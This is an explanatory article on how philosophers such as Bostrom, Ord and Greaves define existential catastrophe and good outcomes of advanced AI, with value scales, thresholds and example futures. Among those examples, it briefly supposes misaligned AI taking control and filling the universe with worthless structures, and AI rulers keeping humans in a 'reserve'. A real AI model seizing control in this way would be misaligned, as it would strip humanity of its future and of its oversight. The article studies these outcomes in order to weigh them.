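# Classifying the long-run outcomes of advanced AI as existential, ambivalent or good

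## What is being sorted, and by what measure

Writers on the long-run effects of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often sort possible futures into three groups. In an existential catastrophe, humanity loses most of the value or potential of its future. A good outcome secures a large share of that value. An ambivalent outcome fits neither description. It may be middling or neutral, combine wonderful and terrible things, or be hard to compare with other outcomes.

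The three labels are informal, since no standard scheme uses exactly these names, and each group of outcomes has its own literature. An older and simpler approach divided outcomes into two groups. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, recounts that the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a rule of thumb for altruists: maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. That rule puts a dull but tolerable future in the same group as a magnificent one. Anyone who wants to separate them must add a second threshold and say where it lies.

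### Why advanced AI raises the question

Clarke and Whittlestone (2022), in *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI*, compare AI with the steam engine and electricity, general purpose technologies that spread widely and greatly changed societies. They list four ways its effects could reach the far future. AI could raise or lower the chance of a global catastrophe, raise or lower the chance of premature human extinction, fix important features of the world for an extremely long time, or change how good the world is at every later point, as eliminating all disease would. They leave open whether the effects will be good or bad on balance.

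Unlike steam and electricity, advanced AI might let people continue to rule after they die. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) describes three limits that rulers have faced so far: they die, they cannot choose the values of the next generation, and they cannot build institutions that will faithfully pursue their goals after their deaths. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities, might remove all three.

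Suppose one government dominates the world and wants its constitution to last forever. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution, with the goal of enforcing it. It then gives the AGI command of the army and police, or builds every military and police machine to obey the constitution. It stores copies of the AGI's neural weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) in several places, so that no single accident can destroy them all. From time to time it reloads the original copy to check whether the working systems have drifted. Forethought compares this check to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what the US Constitution means.

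The government could put all this in place over time. If it can hold power for ten years, it may use that time to secure the next twenty, and use those twenty to secure forty more. Space settlement is another possible route to lasting power. If defending a star system turns out to be much easier than attacking one, whoever claims the systems first may keep them indefinitely. AI systems could also hold lasting power, if humanity hands control to them or loses it to them.

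These arguments rest on proposed mechanisms, and nobody has yet observed any such arrangement at work. Forethought does not claim to be confident that the events will occur. The essay estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will shrink by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or disempowerment by AI. Even for readers who reject that number, if a few decades could settle who controls the long-run future and what they do with it, there is reason to sort the possible outcomes and identify which ones to fear.

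### Events, states and outcomes

People apply the same labels to events, states of the world and outcomes. A takeover is an event, which happens at some time and then ends. A dictatorship in force is a state of the world, which may last a week or a million years. For this classification, an outcome is a complete future history of the world after advanced AI.

In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) use an example to distinguish existential catastrophe from extinction. A totalitarian regime takes control of the Earth and watches everyone so closely that rebellion is impossible. It lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano ruins agriculture for decades and the last humans die. Cotton-Barratt and Ord hold that the worst of the damage came when the regime took over, and they want the term "existential catastrophe" to refer to that event rather than the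 eruption.

Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, also treats an existential catastrophe as a type of event, though an unusual one. The 2004 Boxing Day tsunami counts as a catastrophe partly because of the deaths that were part of the event itself. When people call a totalitarian takeover an existential catastrophe, they mainly have in mind what follows it, across the whole of the future. So classifying events depends on a prior judgement about histories.

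A terrible event may be followed by a recovery, and the same event, such as human extinction, may lead to very different histories. A Forethought essay estimates a more than 50% chance that, if humans died out but most other mammals survived, another species would eventually rebuild civilisation on Earth. Even if none did, the essay gives roughly even odds that aliens would one day settle this part of the cosmos. These are one author's guesses, but they are enough to show that "humans go extinct" does not specify a long-run outcome.

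### The value scale

Judging how much worse one outcome is than another requires a scale. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) builds one from two fixed points. Human extinction with no morally valuable successor has a value of 0, and a best feasible future has a value of 1. The paper defines a best feasible future as one that humanity would reach if things went exceptionally well, at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A near-best future scores above 0.9 and a "mostly-great" one above 0.5.

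Gambles define the values between 0 (extinction) and 1 (a best feasible future). A future has the value 0.3 if a guarantee of it is exactly as good as a lottery with a 30% chance of a best feasible future and a 70% chance of extinction. One future is twice as good as another if a 50–50 gamble between the first and extinction is exactly as good as a guarantee of the second. This method works only for moral views that can rank any two prospects, and not every reasonable view can.

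Zero on the scale is the value of a future with no morally relevant life, and a future in which misery outweighs everything worth having falls below it. A phrase like "half the value of the future" has no clear meaning until the zero point is set. Greaves needs no privileged zero because she measures a difference. She defines the value of humanity's future as the amount that would be lost if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly.

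In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse warned against assuming that a future worth a hundred-thousandth of the best feasible one would be barren or hollow. Even today's world, with all its harm and pain removed, might achieve only a tiny fraction of what a great future could.

Fractions this small usually come from totalism, the view that a future is as good as the sum of the welfare of everyone who ever lives in it. Many authors use it as a default, or at least as the first case to consider. Bostrom addressed his early argument about existential risk to totalist utilitarians, and Greaves observes that the enormous badness of premature extinction follows quite naturally from the view. Under totalism, twice as many equally happy lives are twice as good, so size matters a great deal. Moorhouse and MacAskill count about 20 billion galaxies within reach. If value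 grows in proportion to the resources that people put to good use, an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the value of a best feasible future. Many people find this hard to accept. Cremer and Kemp, in *Democratising Risk*, complain that the most popular definitions of existential risk, including those based on expected value, still come from a single "techno-utopian" approach.

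### Judging before and after the fact

An outcome involves no uncertainty, because everything in it has already happened, but people making decisions face many possible outcomes. The usual way to value these together is to calculate their expected value by multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability and adding up the results.

In an invented example, humanity has a 50% chance of a future worth 0.8 and a 50% chance of one worth 0, so the expected value is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.4. Then a dictatorship seizes the world. There is now a 1% chance that somebody overthrows it and the future worth 0.8 follows, and a 99% chance that it endures and the future is worth 0. The expected value is now 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008, which is 98% lower than before the takeover.

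Suppose the regime does fall in its third year, unlikely as that was. The long-run future turns out to be worth 0.8, so the takeover did it little harm when judged ex post, by what in fact happened. The takeover was still a disaster when judged ex ante, by the probabilities at the time. Both judgements are correct because they answer different questions. Cotton-Barratt and Ord account for both by counting the escape as a separate event, a sudden large gain in expected value (here from 0.008 to 0.8). They call such an event an existential eucatastrophe, borrowing Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn in a fairy tale.

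Both the ex post and ex ante standards have problems. Greaves notes that someone speaking just after a takeover cannot know for certain that it is permanent, so on an ex post standard they cannot be sure that an existential catastrophe has occurred. Under this standard, innocent acts can also count as existential catastrophes. In her example, the delay from helping somebody across the road changes who meets whom and which children are later born, and a century later this leads to a permanent world dictatorship in a way nobody could have foreseen. An ex ante standard avoids this result but requires a choice of which probabilities to use. Cotton-Barratt and Ord mean objective probabilities, while Greaves leans towards those supported by the evaluator's evidence.

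Another of Greaves's cases shows that the size of a loss and its permanence are separate measures, even if the scenarios that worry people usually combine them. In this case, which she calls unrealistic, a sadist creates an astronomical number of people this century, all of them in torment, and life returns to normal after 2200. If the victims outnumber everyone expected to live after 2200, the loss of expected value could match that of extinction, yet it is not permanent in the ordinary sense.

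Lock-in usually means an event after which some values, institutions or distribution of power are practically permanent. The word is a little too strong, because it suggests that change is impossible, and a ruler who could change course at any time but never will has also locked in a course. Forethought therefore prefers a definition by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman that is based on uncertainty. Before the event, it is notably unclear how some feature of the world will turn out in the long run, and afterwards far fewer outcomes remain possible. The feature itself can keep changing. If either the United States or China came to dominate the world after the arrival of superintelligence, its system of government might change many times, and which country won could still shape everything afterwards. On this definition, lock-in is a matter of degree, and good institutions can be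 locked in as well as bad ones.

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that "forever" is ever possible. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, he argues that even a power that dominated Earth's civilisation for a very long time would meet competition from expanding alien civilisations in roughly a billion years. This is a fair objection to "forever" in the literal sense, but a billion years is still long enough for most of the ways people use the idea.

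### Seven example futures

Disagreements about a general definition often appear only when people apply it to specific cases, so the following sections use every definition to sort the same seven futures.

- Empty world: humans die out, and no other thinking or feeling beings ever follow them. Neither a later species on Earth nor an alien civilisation takes up the room they leave.
- Squiggle world: a misaligned AI, one whose goals differ from those its makers intended, fills the reachable universe with worthless structures. Nothing in them is conscious, so they contain no joy and no suffering.
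- Human reserve: AI systems rule, and they waste nearly all the resources of the cosmos while keeping humans alive and comfortable. *Beyond Existential Risk* compares a similar arrangement with the way humans conserve giant pandas.
- Happy successors: humans are gone, and AI minds with rich, happy lives have taken their place. These minds have both intelligence and sentience, the two properties that Greaves takes to make humans special among the species now on Earth.
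- Locked dictatorship: a dictatorship with AI behind it takes over the world, and the chance that anyone ever overthrows it is about 1%. Greaves discusses nearly the same case, and Cotton-Barratt and Ord have an earlier version in which the chance is merely "slight".
- Common-sense utopia: some hundred billion people are alive at any time, free and wonderfully happy, on an unspoilt Earth or beyond it if they choose. The society, which Moorhouse and MacAskill describe, has very little suffering even among animals and digital beings, and it uses only a sliver of the reachable universe.
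- Divided cosmos: different groups hold different regions of space, perhaps in rough proportion to their power when settlement began. Some regions flourish, some go to waste and some are full of suffering.

Unlike the other six outcomes, locked dictatorship is a state with a probability attached. It therefore covers both histories in which the regime lasts and histories, about a hundred times less likely, in which it falls.

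## Existential catastrophe: extinction, lost potential or lost expected value

The three main definitions of existential catastrophe are extinction, the loss of humanity's potential, and the loss of most of the expected value of its future. The later definitions arose because the earlier ones left out cases that seemed just as bad. All three apply to events, but a whole history can be classified as existential if such an event happens in it and humanity never makes up for the loss.

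### Extinction

Cotton-Barratt and Ord see merit in the extinction definition because it draws a natural line and everyone understands it. They suggest that people who mean extinction should say "extinction" and keep "existential catastrophe" for the wider idea. Greaves starts with the simplest version, the extinction of the human species, and finds that nearly every part of it needs revising.

Humanity will eventually go extinct, if only because the universe will run out of usable energy. It would not be a catastrophe for a civilisation to end after lasting as long as physics allows, so the definition of existential catastrophe has to include extinction only when it is premature.

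The word "species" also causes problems. If our descendants changed so much over a million years that biologists would class them as a new species, *Homo sapiens* would be gone, but nobody would necessarily have lost anything. Greaves takes the same view of replacement by genetically enhanced people, AI or another animal that evolved, provided that the replacements are both intelligent and sentient (able to feel). Whether AI systems could meet that condition is disputed.

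Changing the phrase to "intelligent and sentient life on Earth" would solve this problem but tie the definition to one planet. If people built equally good lives elsewhere before the Earth became uninhabitable, an empty Earth would be no catastrophe. The death of everyone here would still be a catastrophe if an alien civilisation were thriving in a distant galaxy. Greaves's definition is therefore the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life.

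Even this version leaves out much of what worries people. Greaves lists three examples:

- A nuclear war or a pandemic kills most people, the survivors live at subsistence level, and advanced civilisation never returns.
- A totalitarian regime takes permanent control of the world, and most people who live after that have wretched lives.
- Extreme climate change permanently cuts the number of people the Earth can support, without making humanity die out any sooner.

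*Beyond Existential Risk* adds the possibility that evolutionary pressures irreversibly erode everything of value. Life continues in all these cases, yet each could destroy nearly as much value as extinction would. The extinction definition also poorly suits some people whose moral views imply that early extinction would not be very bad, because they may still want a term that covers permanent tyranny.

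### Lost potential

Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in this sense in 2002. His best-known definition, from 2013, covers anything that threatens to end Earth-originating intelligent life prematurely, or to permanently and drastically destroy its potential for desirable future development. Greaves reconstructs from this a definition of existential catastrophe, which is the event itself. Confusing the two can make a claim ambiguous. Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* cites a published model of pandemics which assumes that one in ten thousand of a certain kind will cause "an existential risk", leaving it unclear whether those pandemics kill everyone or merely might.

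Bostrom's 2013 paper sorts existential catastrophes into four classes using the idea of technological maturity. A civilisation reaches technological maturity when it comes close to the greatest productivity and control over nature it could feasibly achieve.

- Human extinction: humanity dies out before it reaches technological maturity.
- Permanent stagnation: humanity survives but never reaches maturity. Civilisation might collapse and never recover, or progress might level off somewhat above today's level and far below what is possible.
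- Flawed realisation: humanity reaches maturity, but in a dismal form that nobody can put right. Machines without consciousness might replace people, for example, and run a rich and capable civilisation with nobody there to enjoy it.
- Subsequent ruination: humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and later ruins them for good.

Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, defined an existential catastrophe more briefly, as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. This covers extinction, since an extinct humanity has no potential left. "Humanity" here means roughly the same as Bostrom's "Earth-originating intelligent life". The definition excludes even a terrible new dark age if humanity would eventually recover from it.

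Ord groups catastrophes by what becomes permanent, whereas Bostrom's classes follow the stages of technological development. Ord's categories are extinction, which leaves a world without humans; unrecoverable collapse, which leaves a world without civilisation; and unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation survives in a terrible form with little or no value.

Some of Ord's dystopias would not look terrible to the people living in them. He describes worlds whose people forever fail to recognise some important kind of harm, commit permanently to a single fundamentalist religion, or deliberately replace themselves with machines that cannot feel, without realising what they are giving up. He also argues that, if our potential greatly exceeds what civilisation has achieved so far, freezing the world in its present state would be an existential catastrophe. Irreversibly giving up all further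 technological progress might do this. Ord compares it to parents deciding not to educate a child, which causes no immediate suffering but may already have ruined the rest of the child's life.

An existential catastrophe can be slow, and people may not notice it. For climate change, Ord dates the catastrophe to the point of no return, which might come long before the worst effects. Convergence Analysis concludes that there may be no sudden disaster, only a gradual slide that nobody recognises as a catastrophe while it is happening.

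Under this broad definition, the classification of an outcome depends on what humanity could have achieved as well as on how people live. Two researchers who agree on every fact about a comfortable, static society of ten billion people may still disagree on whether it is an existential catastrophe, because they have different views of how much better things could have been.

Humanity might never suffer a disaster or make an irreversible mistake, and always be able to build a wonderful civilisation, but never do so. Convergence Analysis treats this as distinct from existential catastrophe, because humanity kept its potential and failed to use it. Yet the resulting history might be worth no more than one in which a disaster destroyed that potential in the first century. A scheme that sorts histories by whether they contain a catastrophic event has no obvious place for this case.

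### Three readings of "potential"

Bostrom and Ord both rely on the idea of humanity's potential, but neither defines it exactly. Ord says he deliberately leaves open how the set of possible futures determines our potential. Greaves examines three ways to specify this.

The most natural definition of humanity's potential is the value of the best future that is still possible. Potential in this sense can never rise, because a future that was impossible earlier cannot become possible later. It falls when the best futures become impossible, and an existential catastrophe would be an event that makes it fall drastically.

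A locked dictatorship is a counterexample to this reading. Suppose that before the takeover, the best future humanity could reach is worth 100. Afterwards, there is a 1% chance that somebody overthrows the regime and humanity reaches that same future. The best possible future is still worth 100, so on this reading humanity's potential has not fallen and no existential catastrophe has occurred. Hardly anyone would accept that result, because a 99% chance of endless tyranny is serious despite the small chance of escape.

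An even more basic difficulty is that hardly anything ever becomes strictly impossible. Greaves points out that after human extinction a quantum fluctuation could in principle recreate everyone, atom for atom. If such flukes count, even extinction leaves potential intact. One could count only realistic possibilities, but these differ from fanciful ones in their probability, and a strict cut-off would produce odd results. With a 5% cut-off, a regime with a 4% chance of falling would count as a total loss and one with a 6% chance as no loss at all.

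Ord considers another reading in a note, on which potential is how well things would be expected to go if humanity took the best possible course of action. Greaves rejects this reading, since many of the scenarios that worry people are catastrophic precisely because nobody expects humanity to act well in them. For example, a permanent dictatorship hardly reduces the value of the future if we assume that everybody, including the dictator, will behave as well as possible.

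The remaining option is to weight every future by its probability. Potential is then the same as expected value, and Greaves thinks it would be less confusing to say "expected value".

### Lost expected value

Cotton-Barratt and Ord had reached much the same conclusion in 2015, using the example of a dictatorship from which humanity has only a slight chance of escape. They found that under Bostrom's definition it is unclear whether the dictator's takeover is an existential catastrophe. Denying that it is one seems wrong, since we should try to avoid it for exactly the same reasons that we should try to avoid an existential catastrophe. But calling it one becomes very odd if humanity later escapes, because the loss of potential was not permanent. They thought the problem was that potential comes in degrees, and proposed defining an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of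 a large fraction of expected value. "Value" here means whatever we care about and want in the world, so people with different moral views can use the definition and reach different conclusions.

Under this definition, the same group of people can suffer two existential catastrophes in a row. Suppose the takeover reduces the expected value of the future from 100 to 1. Years later, the regime eliminates the last way anyone could overthrow it, and the value falls from 1 to 0. Cotton-Barratt and Ord count both events because each destroys most of the expected value remaining at the time, although the first loss is 99 times as large as the second in absolute terms. The label depends on the proportion lost, so judging which of two existential catastrophes is worse also requires comparing the absolute amounts.

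Greaves adds the correction that "a large fraction of expected value" must mean a fraction of the value of *humanity's* future. Suppose humanity's future has an expected value of 100, and the future of distant aliens we will never meet has one of 900. Human extinction would then reduce the universe's total expected value of 1,000 by only 10%, too little to count as an existential catastrophe. Greaves avoids this result by comparing every loss with the loss from immediate, painless extinction.

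### The threshold

This comparison gives an exact condition. An event C is an existential catastrophe if

E − E(C) > α × [E − E(X)]

Here E is the expected value of the future as things stand, and E(C) is its expected value if C happens. X is the immediate, painless extinction of humanity. The left side is the expected value lost if C happens, and the square brackets contain the expected value lost if X happens. α is the fraction of the loss from extinction that counts as "large". It must be less than 1, and Greaves suggests that either 90% or 50% would be reasonable.

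Suppose humanity is certain to have a future worth 100 and extinction would leave 0, a loss of 100. Now suppose climate change permanently cuts the number of people who can live at any one time by 60%. Everyone who does live has as good a life as before, and nobody ever settles another planet. On totalism, this leaves a future worth 40, a loss of 60. An event must cause a loss of more than 50 to be existential if α is 0.5, and more than 90 if α is 0.9. Climate change in this example is therefore existential at the first value of α but not at the second.

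Locked dictatorship passes both tests. If life under the regime has no net value, the takeover reduces expected value from 100 to 0.01 × 100 = 1. The best future humanity can reach is still worth 100.

Whether the takeover is existential depends on α, the chance of overthrowing the regime and the quality of life under it. If the regime is worthless, the takeover is existential when the chance of overthrow is below 10% at α = 0.9, or below 50% at α = 0.5. If its subjects live tolerably and its permanent rule would be worth 20, a 1% chance of overthrow gives an expected value after the takeover of 0.99 × 20 + 0.01 × 100 = 20.8. The loss is 79.2, which makes the takeover existential at α = 0.5 but not at α = 0.9. If the regime is a torture chamber worth −50, the loss is 148.5, and the takeover is existential whatever the value of α.

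Greaves does not regard the vagueness of α as a fault, because the ordinary concept is vague in the same way. Ord's language implies a high threshold. He requires most of our potential to be gone, with "very little" left, and 40 out of 100 could hardly be called very little. He also accepts cases where a remote chance of recovery remains, so he too would include Locked dictatorship. Convergence Analysis would write the threshold into the definition by requiring the destruction of "the vast majority" of humanity's potential. It calls smaller lasting losses "non-existential trajectory changes" and warns that "non-existential" does not mean "not important".

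A permanent loss of 5% of the future's value is far below any plausible threshold for an existential catastrophe, but it reduces expected value by the same amount as a 5% chance of extinction. *Beyond Existential Risk* asks why, if we consider catastrophes other than extinction, we should pay attention only to drastic ones. *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions* makes the broader complaint that this vocabulary has absorbed assumptions that began as rules of thumb and that draw people away from calculating expected value. The threshold is convenient for naming events, but it gives no reason to treat a loss of 49% as different in kind from a loss of 51%.

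### How an event lowers expected value

Greaves shows that if the probabilities are evidential, meaning the degrees of confidence that somebody's evidence supports, E(C) can't be calculated by waiting for C to happen and seeing how far people's estimates of the future fall. Human extinction, the clearest existential catastrophe, would not register, because nobody would be left to revise an estimate. A dictatorship might be permanent without showing any sign of it, so its subjects could reasonably go on expecting to be free within a few years. Estimates can also fall because of news, even when nothing bad has happened. Using people's actual beliefs instead of the beliefs their evidence supports would be worse, since a bad day would count as a catastrophe if it made somebody gloomy about humanity.

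The definition needs a way to work out from the present probabilities what they would be if C certainly happened, whether or not anyone would notice. There are two candidates.

The more familiar method is conditioning, which means discarding every possibility in which C does not happen and scaling up the rest until their probabilities add up to 1. People ordinarily update their beliefs this way when they learn something. But conditioning on C also changes the probability of anything that C is a sign of, including things that C does not cause.

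Greaves illustrates this with a case called Secret lock-in. A totalitarian regime takes over the world and life becomes grim. People organise a resistance and expect it to succeed in their lifetimes. But powerful AI technology has made the regime permanent, and only the dictators' inner circle knows. If humanity then discovers the truth, is the discovery an existential catastrophe?

Suppose people living under a dictatorship reasonably give a 10% chance that the regime is permanent, which would make the future worth 0, and a 90% chance that they will overthrow it and have a future worth 100. The expected value is 90. They then discover strong evidence that raises the probability of permanence to 99%, which cuts the expected value to 1. This is a loss of 89 out of 90, so the discovery counts as an existential catastrophe even at α = 0.9, although the dictators did the damage earlier, when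 they took over.

The alternative is counterfactual imaging, which the philosopher David Lewis described. For each possibility in which C does not happen, one asks what would have followed if C had happened and moves the probability to that outcome, instead of discarding the possibility. Finding evidence that a weak regime is permanent would not make the regime strong, because the evidence would be misleading. So the probability of a possibility with a weak regime moves to another with a weak regime, and the same holds for permanent regimes. After imaging, the chance that the regime is permanent is still 10% and the expected value is still 90, so the discovery causes no loss of expected value.

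The same difference between signs and causes divides opinion on Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory. You can take a closed box alone, or take both it and an open box containing a thousand pounds. A very reliable predictor has put a million pounds in the closed box only if it predicted that you would take that box alone. Taking only the closed box is excellent evidence that the million is there but doesn't cause it to be there. Conditioning favours taking only the closed box, while imaging favours taking both, which Greaves says is arguably the right answer.

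She also presents her view of Secret lock-in as a preference. Calling the discovery a catastrophe need not lead to bad decisions, because investigating less would reduce the chance of good news as well as bad. She would still prefer to call the discovery evidence of a catastrophe, and imaging allows her to do so.

Imaging makes the verdict depend on how one describes the event. With the same numbers, imaging on "a regime takes over" lowers the future's expected value from 100 to 90, while imaging on "a regime takes over and is permanent" lowers it to 0. The takeover in Secret lock-in therefore counts as an existential catastrophe only under the fuller description, which nobody outside the inner circle could have given at the time.

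Evidential probabilities also face what Greaves calls the problem of old catastrophes. Suppose that a permanent dictatorship took over in 2010 and everyone has known this since. For someone assessing the takeover in 2023, the evidence already makes it certain, so it causes no loss of expected value and appears not to be a catastrophe. Greaves answers that an event should be judged by the evidence people had before it happened. She adds that philosophers of science face a similar puzzle about how a fact already known to everyone can support a new theory. A solution to that puzzle should also work here.

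### Objective chances

Some of these complications disappear if the probabilities describe the world instead of anyone's evidence, as Cotton-Barratt and Ord intended when they specified objective probabilities. The chance that a dictatorship will last forever can be close to 100% even if nobody suspects it. One can then compare the expected value just before and just after an event. In Secret lock-in, the chance of recovery collapses when the permanent regime takes over, and the later discovery does not reduce it further.

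Objective chance is hard to define. Greaves uses the chances that appear in descriptions of the world at a larger scale than fundamental physics. In this sense, a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads even if physics determines how each toss will land. President Kennedy was speaking in the same sense when he put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even". The probabilities of fundamental physics would not work, because if the laws of physics are deterministic, the actual future has always had a probability of 1 and no event has ever changed the expected value of anything.

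However, there are many larger scales. Chemistry, psychology and political science might each assign a different chance to the same revolution, and it is unclear which of them should determine whether an existential catastrophe has occurred. Perhaps one level of description is the right one, or perhaps an event can be a catastrophe relative to one level and not to another. Greaves thinks either answer might work but needs more development. She leans towards evidential probabilities because they avoid this complication, but thinks someone more troubled by old catastrophes could reasonably choose chances instead.

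The choice matters little for Locked dictatorship, because the case description specifies the 1% chance of overthrow. But it matters a good deal for real events, where people have to guess how strong both the regime and the evidence about it are.

### Dropping "expected"

To avoid arguments about probability, one might define an existential catastrophe as an event that in fact causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. Greaves considers this ex post definition reasonable but notes that earlier writers did not adopt it. The definition still allows people to talk about risk. If a certain kind of takeover would probably ruin the future, making it less likely reduces existential risk.

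She objects with the road-crossing case, in which an ordinary act of kindness leads to a dictatorship through a chain of events no one could trace, and so counts as an existential catastrophe. She considers several responses.

One option is to accept the result. It sounds strange, but it would not give anyone a reason to spend a fortune on preventing people from crossing roads, because refusing to help someone cross was just as likely to lead to disaster in some other untraceable way.

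Another option is to count only the harm contained in the event itself. Helping somebody across the road contains none, so it could cause a catastrophe without being one. But most of what makes extinction or a permanent takeover so terrible comes from its effects over the ages that follow, so this rule would exclude the cases that the term is meant to describe.

One could also require the chain of causes to be predictable, or at least robust, so that slightly different circumstances would have led to the same end. This rules out the act of kindness but not the takeover. But a definition based on predictable losses is already close to one based on expected losses, and Greaves thinks it may be more natural to use expected losses directly.

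### Permanence

Bostrom's definition requires the destruction of potential to be permanent, and Ord's discussion makes clear that he intends the same. A definition based only on the size of the loss does not require permanence. This is why Greaves introduces the case of the sadist, which she calls short-lived astronomical suffering. In this case, life returns to normal after 2200.

Suppose that without the sadist the years up to 2200 would be worth 5 and everything after 2200 would be worth 95. If the victims' suffering is worth −100, the total falls from 100 to 0, the same total as if humanity went extinct today. The inequality therefore classifies the sadist's act as an existential catastrophe, even though the people of 2300 have lost nothing.

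Greaves sees a reason to exclude the case, since nobody studying real risks is worried about an enormous but brief spike of misery. The possibilities that worry people lower the expected welfare of everyone living from the event onwards. Requiring permanence would keep attention on these possibilities.

"Permanent" can be read in two ways here. If we always measure the value of the whole period from the 2020s onwards, the loss is permanent, because it will always be true that the sadist destroyed most of that value. The second reading, which is the useful one, considers only what lies ahead of each later date. On that reading the loss vanishes in 2200, so the sadist is excluded.

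Such a condition would not exclude Locked dictatorship from the existential catastrophes again, even though the regime might fall, provided that we also judge permanence in terms of probabilities. At the time of the takeover, the chance that people will be free in any given later century is about 1% at most, so expected welfare is drastically lower for every later century. If people did become free, that would be a later existential eucatastrophe, and the takeover would still count as an existential catastrophe.

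Adding this condition gives Greaves's preferred definition, in which an existential catastrophe is an event that permanently destroys a large fraction of humanity's expected value. She measures that fraction relative to immediate extinction, uses evidential probabilities, and calculates the event's effect by imaging.

Permanence is a descriptive condition in a definition that otherwise depends on value judgements. The definition could include other descriptive conditions, such as requiring that the catastrophe result from badly managed new technology. Cotton-Barratt and Ord both suggested to Greaves in correspondence that a purely descriptive definition might have advantages, partly because some scientific settings discourage explicit value judgements, but she is not convinced. Each descriptive condition makes the term more informative about the cases people expect to matter, but less able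 to cover cases they have not thought of. So far, the only purely descriptive definition is extinction, which has the gaps already described.

### Empty world, Squiggle world and Locked dictatorship

The table applies the main definitions to the first three of the example futures that writers would most readily call existential catastrophes. "Yes" means the future contains an existential catastrophe under that definition.

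| Definition | Empty world | Squiggle world | Locked dictatorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life | Yes | Yes, if the AI is not sentient | No |
| Lost potential, read as the best future still possible | Yes, ignoring quantum flukes | Yes, ignoring quantum flukes | No |
| Lost potential, as Ord uses the term | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lost value, ex post | Yes | Yes | Yes, with a probability of about 99% |
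| Lost expected value, with α at 0.5 or 0.9 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Empty world is the easiest case to classify, but only because the example gives the complete history and rules out any successors. Someone who knows only that humans are about to die out should allow for the possibility that another intelligent species will evolve. If that species would probably build a future as good as ours, the expected loss would be much smaller, and at a high α the event might not count as an existential catastrophe.

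Whether Squiggle world meets the extinction definition depends on whether the AI is sentient, which the example leaves open. The structures that fill the universe are unconscious, but if the AI that builds them can feel, one intelligent, sentient, Earth-originating being is still alive and strictly there has been no extinction. One sentient AI hardly changes the value of a universe full of worthless objects, so the definitions based on value give the same answer either way. Under Bostrom's classes, Squiggle world is a flawed realisation if the AI counts as Earth-originating intelligent life and an extinction if it does not. Squiggle world could even be worse than Empty world, because an AI that fills the reachable universe might take space in which alien civilisations would otherwise have flourished. Greaves's measure includes this harm because it would not have happened if humanity had simply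 died out.

Locked dictatorship is the only one of the three outcomes that the definitions classify differently. One definition excludes it because some people are still alive, and another because a better future is still barely possible. These reasons have little to do with how bad the dictatorship is, and both would hold even if the chance of escape were one in a billion. Of the remaining definitions, the ex post one can be applied conclusively only when the regime falls or humanity's history ends. The expected-value definition can be applied in advance, which makes it more useful to anyone who still has time to prevent the takeover.

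## Good outcomes: how close to the best they must come

A future can avoid existential catastrophe and still disappoint nearly everyone. Writers who call an outcome good set the bar at four different heights:

- The future contains no existential catastrophe. This is Bostrom's "OK outcome", which rules out disasters without requiring any achievement.
- The future is better than nothing, or better than today.
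- The future matches common-sense ideals, so that people are happy and free and the great evils of the present are gone.
- The future achieves most of the best feasible value, which means a score above 0.5 for a mostly-great future and above 0.9 for a near-best one.

A future could be better than today's world and still worse than an empty one, if misery outweighs happiness in today's world as a whole. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, compares possible futures with a "present-day" future, which extends the main features of today's world for as long as a utopia might last and counts only human lives. Counting animals could lower this baseline considerably. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the suffering from animal farming may cancel most or all of the gains in human wellbeing so far.

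Common-sense utopia is a detailed statement of the third standard. In it, a hundred billion people choose among many groups and cultures, and they may do almost anything that does not harm others. Science and technology advance without endangering the world, bargaining has replaced war, and people have repaired the natural environment. Moorhouse and MacAskill call the attitude that this would be at least a mostly-great future "easygoing liberalism". It holds that what matters is people getting to live the lives they want, so abundance and freedom are more or less enough. *No Easy Eutopia* argues at length that abundance and freedom are not enough.

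### Easy and fussy views

Moorhouse and MacAskill call a near-best future "eutopia". If eutopia is easy, a wide range of futures come close to the best, and a society could reach one without trying. If it is hard, only a narrow range of futures achieve most of the feasible value, and many futures that seem advanced, vast and full of things we care about fall far short.

Which of these is true depends partly on one's moral view. To classify a view, Moorhouse and MacAskill take the futures in which humanity survives, weighted by their probability, and assume that people try no harder than they do today to bring about whatever is best. If the view implies that mostly-great futures are very unlikely under these assumptions, say below 1%, it is fussy. The more likely such futures are, the more easygoing the view is.

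The assumption about effort distinguishes how few possible futures count as great from how likely we are to reach one. Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aircraft, but aircraft are common because engineers try to build them, a comparison also found in MacAskill's series. Even on a fussy view, a great future might be likely if enough people aimed at it, and that depends on whether their moral beliefs converge.

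Fussiness has the uncomfortable implication that we should hope for a 60% chance of eutopia and a 40% chance of extinction rather than the certainty of any one of many truly wonderful futures. We can hope for this gamble without being committed to taking it, because a moral view can rank outcomes by value and still forbid some ways of pursuing the best ones.

### How one mistake could cost most of the value

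Moorhouse and MacAskill begin their case by observing that, since the invention of agriculture, most people have lived in societies with some mixture of slavery, the subjugation of women, cruel punishment and rigid hierarchy based on birth. Often even the victims did not see that these practices were wrong. Prevailing moral beliefs sustained them, so greater wealth alone would not have ended them.

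On many moral views, the present also contains a catastrophe. A cosmopolitan might point to the millions of children who die each year from easily preventable diseases, an opponent of abortion to the more than 70 million abortions a year, and a socialist to extreme inequality. If any of them is right, the modern world has lost much of its potential value through a flaw that many people do not recognise.

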